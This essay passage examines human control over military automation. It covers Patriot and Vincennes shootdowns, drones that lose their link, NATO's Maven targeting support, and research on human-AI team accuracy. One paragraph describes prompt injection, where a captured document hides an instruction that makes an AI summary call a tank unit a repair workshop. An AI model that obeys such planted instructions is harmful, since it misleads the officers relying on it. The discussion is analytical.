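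An experiment could test whether crews who know how often the software errs are able to act on that knowledge. Researchers would tell every crew the true error rate, then vary how much time crews had to decide and whether they could overrule the software themselves or needed a superior's approval. If crews that knew the software was unreliable still let its mistakes through while waiting for approval, the armed force would have to change its rules, because a better display would not help.

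## Human control at machine speed

The air-defence officer with eight seconds for a twenty-second check is hypothetical, but real crews have had to decide under similar pressure. At machine speed, a system completes its decision cycle before a person can assess the situation and change the outcome. Air defence reached that point decades ago, and investigators have examined several cases in which crews shot down the wrong aircraft, only partly because of speed.

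### A ten-second budget

Suppose a projectile flies towards a base at 300 metres per second and the radar detects it 3 kilometres away, ten seconds before it arrives. The system needs three seconds to track it, and the interceptor needs four to reach it. That leaves three seconds for a person to judge what the object is and act.

The machine always takes seven seconds, so later detection cuts only the time left for the person. If the radar detects the projectile at 2.5 kilometres, the total time falls by a sixth, but the person's time falls by more than half, to 1.3 seconds. Detection at 6 kilometres would leave the person 13 seconds. A longer-range radar may therefore do more for human control than a better screen.

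As time runs short, the person's role moves down a scale much like Amoroso and Tamburrini's. With minutes available, a person can *decide* what to shoot at. With less time, the person can only *approve* the software's choice, and with a few seconds, only *veto* it. When even a veto would come too late, people can only *set conditions in advance*, such as the directions in which the guns may fire.

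When a system acts unless an operator vetoes it, instead of waiting for approval, the risk from the operator's hesitation shifts from the base to anyone the system has misidentified. The countdown in the Dutch naval interface shifts risk in the same way.

The American Patriot missile system can be switched between two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if the operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley, a US Army psychologist who has worked with air-defence systems for more than 35 years, was told by one of the manufacturer's engineers that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the airspace is more crowded and misidentification is much more likely.

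### Two aircraft lost to Patriot

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The system had sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and received no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

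The crucial error occurred before anyone made a decision, when the Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter, since the coalition knew what threat Iraq posed. It also thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, if the crew had waited. But the Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

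Commanders then put the launchers on standby so that somebody would take a second look before the system fired. Eleven days after the first loss, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. Standby gave the tactical director at battalion headquarters control over firing, but as Hawley tells it, he ordered the launchers to "ready" only to prepare them, without realising that this would let them fire. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the nonexistent target, hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

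During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition flights in the same period. Patriot therefore shot down only about one coalition flight in 20,000, but the two friendly aircraft made up 18% of its engagements. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a very rare misclassification can account for a large share of the shots. The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for these conditions, and it recommended more operator control.

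### Minutes on the Vincennes

The crew of the USS Vincennes had more time in 1988. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) put the time from first radar contact to the decision to fire at seven minutes and five seconds. Captain Will Rogers learned of a possible threat about three minutes and forty seconds before he decided to fire. He was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and one of his ship's guns had jammed.

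Early on, an operator picked up a military IFF signal and attributed it to the airliner. He had left his equipment pointed at the airport, which the Iranian air force also used, so the signal may have come from another aircraft there. From then on the crew called the contact an F-14 fighter. A sailor looked for the flight in the airline schedule and missed it, partly because the room was dark, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. One officer jumped up and said the contact might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

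Rogers had proposed firing at 20 miles but held off. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before his decision, an officer told him that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the Aegis combat system showed it climbing through 12,000 feet. The officer could have read the altitude off the console in front of him, but he relied on a junior colleague who was shouting.

The investigators found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. They found no culpable conduct by the crew and said Iran shared responsibility because it let an airliner fly over a battle. Of the senior officers who reviewed the inquiry, General George Crist thought the false report might have been pivotal, while Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that one piece of information would have been decisive.

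During the same minutes, the captain of the USS Sides, a frigate nearby, judged the aircraft harmless. His decision was easier because he was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading for his ship. Still, his judgment makes it hard to blame time pressure alone.

In a similar case in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, having mistaken a returning jet for an anti-ship missile. Both crew members of the first jet ejected. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. After the first report of the shooting, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

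### What the inquiries blamed

The table separates the part that speed played from causes that had built up earlier or that a quick check could have caught.

| Shootdown | Speed | Training | Equipment and displays | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | About a minute to decide | Crews practised on generic threats, not false alarms | Faulty IFF on the aircraft; criteria too broad | Missing IFF codes and communications gear; flight routes that ignored Patriot's position |
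| F/A-18, 2003 | Launch as soon as a launcher was ready | Rote drills; trust in the system | False missile track | An order that meant one thing to the director and another to the system |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Under four minutes for the captain, during a gun battle | An air-defence coordinator who had learned only on the job | No live altitude on the large screens | Nobody verified the altitude report |
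| F/A-18, 2024 | Two missiles fired within about a minute | Too little practice with the carrier group | Failing IFF and data link | An air-defence plan that did not reach every unit |

Speed made all four situations worse, but many of the other problems had existed for weeks or years. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces the chain of causes back to designers who automated tasks without working out what was left for the operator. Trials had shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but operators' training did not include this information. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to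 keep track of aircraft.

The inquiries mostly did not blame individuals. US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado (American Forces Press Service, 2004). In the F/A-18 case, however, a board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks this recommendation relied on hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

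Giving people a larger role might have saved the Tornado, which was lost through automation bias, but would not by itself have saved the airliner, because the Vincennes crew acted against correct data. In both cases, nobody checked the conclusion against independent evidence in time.

### Has air defence already emptied human control of meaning?

Bode and Watts (2021) draw a much broader conclusion from this history in *Meaning-less Human Control*. After cataloguing 28 air-defence systems and studying four whose failures brought down civilian or military aircraft, they argue that human control has become meaningless in two senses. Operators can't deliberate, because the systems are too fast and complex and demand too much of them. The phrase "human control" has also come to mean less as militaries have handed one task after another to machines.

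Bode and Watts are especially worried about the precedent set by air-defence systems, which at least 89 militaries use and few people object to. They think this everyday practice has created an unspoken norm that a minimal human role is acceptable, while diplomats in Geneva are still debating what the role should be. They want a treaty to require that operators understand how the system selects targets, understand the situation, and can scrutinise the system's choices instead of merely trusting them.

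Hawley, who supports the use of such systems, describes much the same problem from inside the US Army. American rules require "positive human control" of air defences, but in his experience officials consider the rule satisfied if someone is sitting at the console. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) reports the views of military, legal, technical and civil-society experts, collected for a project that Bode leads. One theme was that AI should not reduce human decisions to a veto or nominal approval.

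People can control a defensive system through the limits they set before it fires. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways to exercise control. Militaries can restrict the weapon's targets, area and operating time, keep civilians out of its surroundings, and have someone supervise it and intervene when necessary. The MANTIS guns in the Berlin workshop's scenario depend mostly on such limits, and Amoroso and Tamburrini accept milder human control for some defences of this kind.

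Requiring a person's approval can also defeat the purpose of the defence. A commentary in War on the Rocks says ship self-defence systems may work less well with a human in the loop than without one. After the second friendly-fire loss to Patriot, the US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Patriot caused no more friendly-fire losses during the invasion, but Hawley points out that getting permission would often have taken too long to stop a ballistic missile. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

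Prior decisions can provide real control, but the Tornado's crew died largely because of bad prior decisions about missile criteria, codes, routes and training. Anyone who defends a system by saying that people set its limits should therefore have to show that those limits fit the place where it is operating.

Bode and Watts study failures, which is a good way to learn how control breaks down but not how often. They make a strong case that supervision of some air defences has been nominal at the moment of firing. Their claim that this practice has lowered the standard of human control for all autonomous weapons is harder to establish, because governments can accept automatic fire at mortar shells and still reject it against people.

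### When automated systems react to one another

Limits that work for one system can fail when several interact, as in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the stock market plunged. According to American regulators, a large investor used a program to sell futures contracts (bets on the future level of the market) at a pace tied to trading volume, without regard to price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold even faster.

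Something similar could happen between armed forces. Suppose one side's radar switches on when a drone approaches. The other side's software treats the radar as preparation for an attack and sends more drones, and the first side's guns open fire. Each commander might have approved every rule on their own side without having seen the other side's rules.

The parallel does not extend to the remedies. In 2010, the Chicago exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the main futures contract for five seconds, after which its price began to recover. Other exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Enemies have no shared institution that can pause a battle, and nobody can undo a missile strike.

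War is slower than automated trading in some respects. Flemisch and colleagues note that trading programs face no physical speed limit and that their users can copy them indefinitely. Missiles take time to fly, and launchers run out of them. The comparison with trading is therefore closest for cyber operations, where software attacks software, and much weaker for guns and ships.

### Drones that lose their link

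In Ukraine, pilots of small attack drones often lose control because the radio link fails, even when they have plenty of time to judge a target. Jamming can cut the link during the final approach, and hills or buildings can block it as the drone descends. Both sides have therefore fitted some drones with software that locks on to the target the pilot has chosen and uses the camera to steer the rest of the way.

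Militaries have a strong incentive to use autonomous navigation. Kateryna Bondar (2025), an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated that it raised the share of attacks that reached their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. This is a wartime estimate, not the result of a controlled trial, but even a much smaller gain would make the software attractive.

In June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked bombers at Russian airfields with drones smuggled nearby in lorries. The service said that operators flew the drones remotely, and that some drones that lost their signal used AI to complete the mission along a planned route. The bombers were large and parked at known military bases, which made it easier for people to exercise control in advance.

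A moving target on a road is harder. If a drone flying at 25 metres per second loses its link 500 metres from a truck, the pilot can do nothing for the last 20 seconds, and in that time the truck may pull up beside an ambulance. The pilot still chose the truck, so the attack resembles one with an older "fire and forget" missile. A drone that picks its own target takes much more control away from the pilot. Ukrainian military intelligence reported the same month that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself, though this is Ukraine's account of an enemy weapon.

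Designers must also decide what the drone does when its link to the pilot fails. If the drone aborts, the enemy can stop every attack with a jammer, but if it continues, no one can call it off. One compromise is to let it continue only if the pilot had already confirmed the target and the link failed in the last few seconds of flight.

### What limits set in advance can and cannot do

When control moves earlier, people can still limit where, when and against what a weapon may act, which can greatly reduce the risk. For example, if civilians turn up at random and at the same rate everywhere, limiting a drone to searching 5 square kilometres for ten minutes, instead of 50 square kilometres for two hours, reduces the expected number of unplanned encounters by a factor of 120.

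Limits on time and area are also more dependable than limits on the type of target. A drone needs only a clock to keep to its ten minutes and a reliable position to stay within the boundary, though jamming can interfere with its positioning. To obey a limit on target type, it has to identify the target correctly. The Patriot battery was supposed to fire in self-defence only at anti-radiation missiles, but it fired at a target that its computer had misclassified as one.

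In automatic mode, people lose the chance to judge individual cases. A rule can exempt ambulances, but it can't identify an ordinary van that a farmer is using to take his wounded neighbour to hospital. This hardly matters for an incoming shell, and three seconds would not allow much judgment anyway. It can matter a great deal for an aircraft or a vehicle. The crew often has minutes to decide in those cases, but gives them up if it leaves the system in automatic mode because missiles are fast.

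## Human control over decision support and information operations

Decision-support systems analyse data and recommend options, while a person formally decides. For example, a headquarters planning the next day's air strikes usually has hours to do so, and an officer approves each target. But software may have found the target, ranked it first and selected the images the officer sees.

Diplomats have paid much less attention to decision-support systems than to autonomous weapons. Woodcock (2023), in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*, reports on a session in The Hague where Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, explained that an autonomous weapon can carry out its own decision, whereas a decision-support system needs a person to act on its output. That person is a safeguard only if the software still leaves them a decision to make.

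The HFM panel addressed the problem in October 2024 at HFM-377, its Amsterdam symposium on information warfare, which drew 180 participants from 28 countries. According to NATO's summary, the organisers wanted to separate imagined problems, such as "killer robots", from what they saw as the real ones, the speed and complexity of modern warfare. They argued that people also need control over how a headquarters interprets data and coordinates its actions.

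### How software narrows a targeting decision

NATO is developing a targeting system that should reduce 10,000 potential targets to a ranked list of 1,000, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future capabilities. The goal is to more than halve the time to a decision while preserving meaningful human control, according to the command's *Next Generation Targeting Helps NATO Move Faster from Information to Decision* (2026).

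The table follows that description, with a detection step added and hypothetical examples of what each step could hide.

| Step | What the software does | What the officer may never consider |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Combines national data in one picture | A place no sensor has looked at recently |
| Detecting | Labels objects as potential targets | That a "fuel truck" might carry drinking water |
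| Applying rules | Checks targets against rules of engagement, the commander's intent and legal thresholds | Circumstances nobody wrote into the rules |
| Ranking | Cuts 10,000 targets to 1,000 | The other 9,000 |
| Matching | Proposes a weapon for each target | Waiting, or sending another drone to look |
| Displaying | Filters out "noise" | Evidence against the recommendation |
| Setting the pace | Delivers targets faster than the staff could find them | A colleague's second opinion |

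The officer approves or rejects a target only after this. The legal step is especially risky because it can look as though someone has already made the legal judgment. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross told the Hague session that software can supply only a technical stand-in for that judgment. It may detect that a man is carrying a weapon, but whether soldiers may lawfully attack him depends on what he is doing and who is nearby.

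The ranking step is hard to check because an officer can reject a bad target on the list but can't see that a more important one is missing. A headquarters could have officers inspect a random sample of the targets left off the list. If they checked 50 of the 9,000 and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be almost 6% (about 520 targets) at 95% confidence.

NATO's developers also expect the system to let smaller staffs validate more targets. If ten officers each work 12 hours on a list of 1,000 targets, they have just over seven minutes per target. Five officers checking 2,000 targets in the same hours would have less than two minutes per target, though a person would still decide every case. Unlike a gun crew responding to a shell in the air, these officers would be short of time because their own commanders wanted more targets. Davison asked whether the laws of war in effect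 set a speed limit, since the judgment they require takes time.

Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence firm Thales, pointed out that people have a better chance of catching errors when software only describes the situation than when it recommends an action. Van Diggelen suggested showing the advantages and disadvantages of several actions instead of only the highest-scoring one. This would help with the matching step, provided the options include doing nothing.

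Klonowska doubts that "control" is the right word because she thinks it implies a person who judges independently of the machine, when in practice nobody can separate the two influences. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), a policy brief, calls this mixture of human and machine influence "distributed agency". The objection is a good reason not to treat approval as proof of control, but testers can still estimate the software's influence. They could have some officers judge targets from the evidence alone and others with a recommendation, using cases with known answers. If the recommendation makes officers approve more schools as targets, as well as more barracks, it is replacing their judgment.

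### What the Amsterdam symposium concluded

NATO's summary of the symposium warns that technology is changing war much faster than people and societies can adapt. It urges the HFM panel to keep human factors from becoming "the first victim of speed (again)". The word "again" could refer to cases like the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

The organisers recommended testing AI repeatedly in operational settings, with users, engineers and scientists working together from the start. They also called for better measures of human control, a need that the symposium's papers on trust, team metrics and the AI lifecycle each partly addressed.

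Multi-domain operations, which coordinate forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, pose two further difficulties. Commands need a shared picture of the situation, and someone must work out which available effect is best. A commander who wants to stop enemy supplies from crossing a river could have aircraft destroy the bridge or a cyber unit shut down the railway's signals. But the bridge may also carry ambulances, and the signals may protect passenger trains. Software that ranks the two options needs a common scale for these harms, so whoever sets the scale makes part of the commander's moral decision. Van Diggelen would let software calculate safety and military effectiveness but leave the trade-off between them to people.

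Finlayson, Hoyle and colleagues (2025), in *Making An Impact*, propose a similar division for planning information operations, which aim to change what people think and do. Their tool, IMPACT, is unrelated to the American base-defence project of the same name. It follows three phases of Dutch army planning: understanding the situation, judging possible courses of action, and deciding. Planners have to consider many groups besides the enemy, and the physical, virtual and psychological factors that affect them. They can receive more intelligence than they have time to review.

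IMPACT analyses the data and suggests options, while people decide which data about a society matter, how to process them and what the findings mean. Finlayson and colleagues want people to keep control of selection and prioritisation, but NATO plans to automate prioritisation in its targeting project. The conflict is somewhat indirect, because missile launchers are easier to rank than a town's worries. Even IMPACT does some of the selection if it leaves a possible course of action out of its suggestions.

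Finlayson and colleagues give two main reasons for keeping people at the centre: AI reasoning was immature, and AI cannot understand how a message will affect its audience emotionally. The first reason has dated quickly because AI now reasons far better. The second was partly about values, and that part holds up better, because even a perfect prediction that a message will frighten people does not settle whether an army should frighten them. Their demonstration on a scenario illustrates how work is divided between people and the tool, but a trial with planners would be needed to show whether they question its suggestions.

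### When beliefs are the target

The effects of an influence operation are diffuse and delayed. Suppose an army spreads a message urging a town's residents to leave before a battle. Some leave the next day and others three weeks later, perhaps because of the message or because the shops have closed. The operators had plenty of time to think beforehand, but they can't withdraw a message that thousands of people have copied, and they may never learn whether it worked. They have to exercise most of their control before publication, by deciding whom to address and which claims to rule out.

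In *Designing AI-Enabled Countermeasures to Cognitive Warfare*, van Diggelen, Rowa and colleagues (2025) expect AI to increase foreign information operations on social media, which may overwhelm human defenders. Using AI to counter these operations puts freedom of expression at risk. In an invented example, software screens a million posts a day, of which 1,000 come from a hostile campaign. It catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so 9,990 of the 10,980 flagged posts are innocent. Checking each flagged post for one minute would take 183 hours a day, or about 23 people working eight-hour shifts. A government that removed every flagged post without checking them would remove about ten innocent posts for each hostile one.

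Information operations can also target the operator. Kox, van Riemsdijk and Kerstholt (2024), in *From Exploitation to Augmentation*, warn that AI can use personal profiles to manipulate people into choices that conflict with their true values. This poses a problem for the 2019 definition, which measures control by whether people can bring about what they want. If an enemy has changed what a commander wants, the commander may have time and influence and feel well informed while still carrying out the enemy's plan.

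Fact-checking would catch only some of this manipulation. According to NATO's summary, the effect of information matters more in cognitive warfare than whether it is true. An enemy could send an analyst only accurate reports of an ally's mistakes until the analyst stopped trusting the ally. One precaution would be to record the commander's aims before an operation and have officers who had not seen the same material review any later changes to them. Because the aims might change for good reasons, the review could flag possible manipulation but not prove it.

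### Generative AI in command work

Generative AI can also narrow a decision by leaving information out of a summary. If a model condenses 40 reports into one fluent page and omits the only report that mentions a hospital, an officer cannot detect the omission from the page alone. Links to the original reports would let the officer check what the summary says, but the officer would find the omission only by opening reports that the summary doesn't mention.

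*Human Factors and Human Systems Integration of Military Applications of Generative AI* (Flemisch, 2025), a slide presentation in NATO's 2025 proceedings on the subject, calls transparency and meaningful human control "key". Frank Flemisch, who helped develop HFM-330's bow-tie model, compares people and AI to a rider and a horse, with the rider able to hold the reins tightly or loosely. He also contrasts fast thinking with slower, conscious thought, and insists that "we need to speed up" because adversaries such as Putin are not waiting. Speed conflicts with meaningful human control whenever a commander needs the slower kind of thought. He identifies this tension but reports no experiment on how commanders should resolve it.

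Messier 42, a security company that took part in the meeting, was more worried about enemies. Its *Rethinking Trust* (2025) lists false data from compromised sensors as a threat, along with prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI model in the material it reads. A captured document might, for example, contain an instruction to describe a tank unit as a repair workshop, and an officer who saw only the model's summary would have no reason to object.

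### Maven in NATO headquarters

NATO commands now use decision support routinely. In April 2025 the alliance said its operational headquarters would start using the Maven Smart System, made by the American firm Palantir, within 30 days (Breaking Defense, *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension*, 2025). By March 2026 Maven was installed at two headquarters and about to reach a third. Vice Admiral James Morley told Janes (2026) that month that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

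Three months later, on 22 June, NATO's version of the Maven Smart System reached full technical operational capability. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) adds that the system met all the operational command's requirements and received security accreditation for classified networks. The system can run various AI models, including those from France's Mistral and America's Meta.

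These milestones show that the software works and that NATO has cleared it for missions, but not how it affects commanders' judgment. NATO had planned to study that effect with a different prototype in a 2023 exercise. NATO Allied Command Transformation's fact sheet *Human Considerations in Artificial Intelligence for Command and Control* (2023) describes software to help develop and monitor a commander's "critical information requirements", the things the commander most needs to know. Such software can narrow a decision very early by influencing which questions the commander asks. The fact sheet gives the experiment's aims but not its results.

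Exercises with Maven could provide better evidence, but NATO also uses Maven to run them. During Steadfast Deterrence 2026, Maven automated some of the scripting and the opposing forces' responses. If a headquarters uses the same system to respond, both sides may share its blind spots. An enemy move written by people who had not used Maven would be a fairer test.

### Iran and Gaza

The American war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the largest documented use of Maven. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reported that the US military had confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, counts more than 1,000 targets struck with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't show how long officers spent on each target, since planners could have approved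 many of them earlier. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The role of AI is disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. Its sources were officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, who listed old intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). Erfan's headline overstates the officials' account by naming only AI as a cause.

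David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision. That would be consistent with Bloomberg's account, because in decision support, software normally recommends a target and a person approves it. The important question is whether that person could have discovered that the site was a school. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows that old data and a weak review can cause such a disaster without AI. To blame Maven, investigators would need evidence that it made the error more likely or the review less careful.

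The US military has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could help if the verifying system has newer or different data. If it relies on the same outdated satellite image, it will probably confirm the mistake, and an officer who sees two systems agree may check even less.

In Gaza, the Israeli army has acknowledged using a system called the Gospel to produce targets quickly. Its use of another system, Lavender, is contested. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, citing interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking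 intelligence. If the officer's account is accurate, his approval was close to what diplomats call nominal control, but other officers may have worked differently.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm, which instead rose. But the US also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, the year it set up Project Maven, so the rise may have had little to do with the software.

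The symposium papers can explain how a recommendation might weaken an officer's judgment, and the case reports suggest where that may have happened, but neither can show how often it happens. For Minab, the most useful evidence would be a record of which images the officer saw, how old they were, how long the review took, and how many of Maven's other recommendations the same staff rejected that day.

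## Whether operators can control AI more competent than they are

A record of what the officer saw before the Minab strike would help investigators only if a careful officer could have recognised the school. Most research on human control also assumes that a person with good information and enough time can tell when the machine is wrong. The report on the panel's 2018 symposium predicted machine team members with much higher computational competence than people, but still required human sovereignty over them. Human authority poses little problem when the machine only calculates faster, but if the software is also better than the officer at telling a school from a barracks, the officer's final say may make decisions worse.

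### When an override helps

Suppose an AI gives a wrong answer at rate e. Its operator catches a wrong answer with probability d and wrongly overrides a correct one with probability f. Out of all decisions, the operator turns a share e·d from wrong to right and a share (1 − e)·f from right to wrong. Overriding therefore improves accuracy only if

e·d > (1 − e)·f

The table applies this to an operator who catches 60% of the AI's errors (d = 0.6) and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct answers (f = 0.05).

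| AI's error rate alone | Errors the operator removes | Errors the operator adds | Error rate of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| 7.7% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 7.7% |
| 2% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 5.7% |

The operator is equally skilled in every row. With the best AI, the operator and AI together make almost three times as many errors as the AI would alone. A defence ministry could easily miss this, because replacing the worst AI with the best one still cuts the pair's error rate from 12% to 5.7%. This operator would improve on the best AI's accuracy only if they wrongly overrode fewer than about one in 80 of its correct answers.

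The calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but they seldom are. If an officer approves an attack on a truck that the AI has wrongly labelled hostile, innocent people may die, whereas wrongly rejecting a real target leaves the enemy with a truck. Even with the best AI, the override is worth having if a wrong approval is more than about four times as bad as a wrong rejection. For a missile heading towards a ship, a wrong rejection may be the worse mistake.

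The model also assumes that an override replaces the wrong answer with the right one. That is true if the only answers are friend and enemy, but an officer who rejects the first of a thousand ranked targets may pick another wrong one.

Finally, d stays at 0.6 however good the AI becomes, which probably overestimates the operator. A better AI makes fewer obvious mistakes, so its remaining errors may be harder to spot, and automation bias makes people look less closely. If d fell to 0.2 with the best AI, a wrong approval would have to be more than twelve times as harmful as a wrong rejection to justify the override.

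### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports differences in Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23). The pair did better than either partner alone when the person was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

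Vaccaro and colleagues discuss two tasks that show how much the combined accuracy of a person and an AI depends on the person. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. In the model, e was 0.27 in both tasks, so the difference came entirely from d and f. The bird classifiers must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

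Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). Without the outlying experiments, the loss shrank to −0.20.

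The comparison with the better partner comes from only 54 experiments, against 451 for the comparison with people alone, so most of the experiments did not show whether the AI would have done better by itself. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models in it are probably weaker than current ones. Its numbers also depend on AI, and a second AI system rechecked the figures from 30 papers. It found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes, but with a sample that small, almost one paper in ten could still contain mistakes.

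*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) draws a narrower conclusion from the earlier evidence. It finds that when a decision can be evaluated and the AI is already stronger at it, people have repeatedly made results worse unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration. Some designs work even when the people are much weaker than the AI.

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with the help of AI systems. Alone, the people got slightly more than a third right, and a randomly chosen AI got a little over half. The teams got 81.7%, which beat even the best AI on the team for each question. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AI responses, so the people contributed mostly by choosing well between them. People can sometimes recognise a correct answer they could not have produced. A targeting staff might therefore ask two AI systems for separate assessments, though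 their agreement would mean little if both had been trained on the same images.

Medical researchers had success with a different design. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI were more accurate than either alone, because people and AI made different errors that partly cancelled out. But the researchers pooled the diagnoses statistically, and no doctor had a veto. A headquarters with hours to decide could copy this design by having several officers record their judgments before they see the AI's, but a gun crew would not have time.

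*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) analyses mathematically when combining two answers can help. The partners must not make too many of the same errors, and their confidence must be higher when they are right. Suppose an officer and a classifier each misjudge ten contacts in 100. If their errors are independent, they disagree on about 18 contacts, and each is right about nine of those. If the more confident partner is usually right, they can settle most of the 18 correctly. If they always misjudge the same ten contacts, they never disagree, and no rule for combining their answers can help. An officer whose only information comes from the software's display is likely to share many of its errors.

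Guo and colleagues give a simple formula for how much overlap is too much, but it applies only to partners who do little better than chance, so a navy could not use it to approve a good classifier. Their results also don't cover discussions in which the partners arrive at a new answer together.

People may also need practice with the particular AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants were told whether their decisions were right. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions with no practice. When participants got both AI explanations and feedback, human–AI pairs tended to do better than the human or AI alone, whichever was better (g = 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes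 zero). With explanations but no feedback, pairs did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). None of the experiments varied the feedback itself, so something else about those studies may explain the difference.

If feedback does matter, analysts will find it hard to learn from targeting. An analyst who wrongly rejects a barracks as a target may never find out, because nobody attacks it or goes to look. Berger and colleagues point out that late or unreliable feedback obstructs learning. Exercises with known answers could provide better feedback, but the analyst would be learning about the exercise's targets rather than real enemy targets.

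### Which military judgments can anyone check?

AI can be far better than people at one task and worse at another. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reported that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof ran to 17 million lines, too many for anyone to sensibly read. But it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Mathematicians who could not have found the proof can therefore be sure that it is right.

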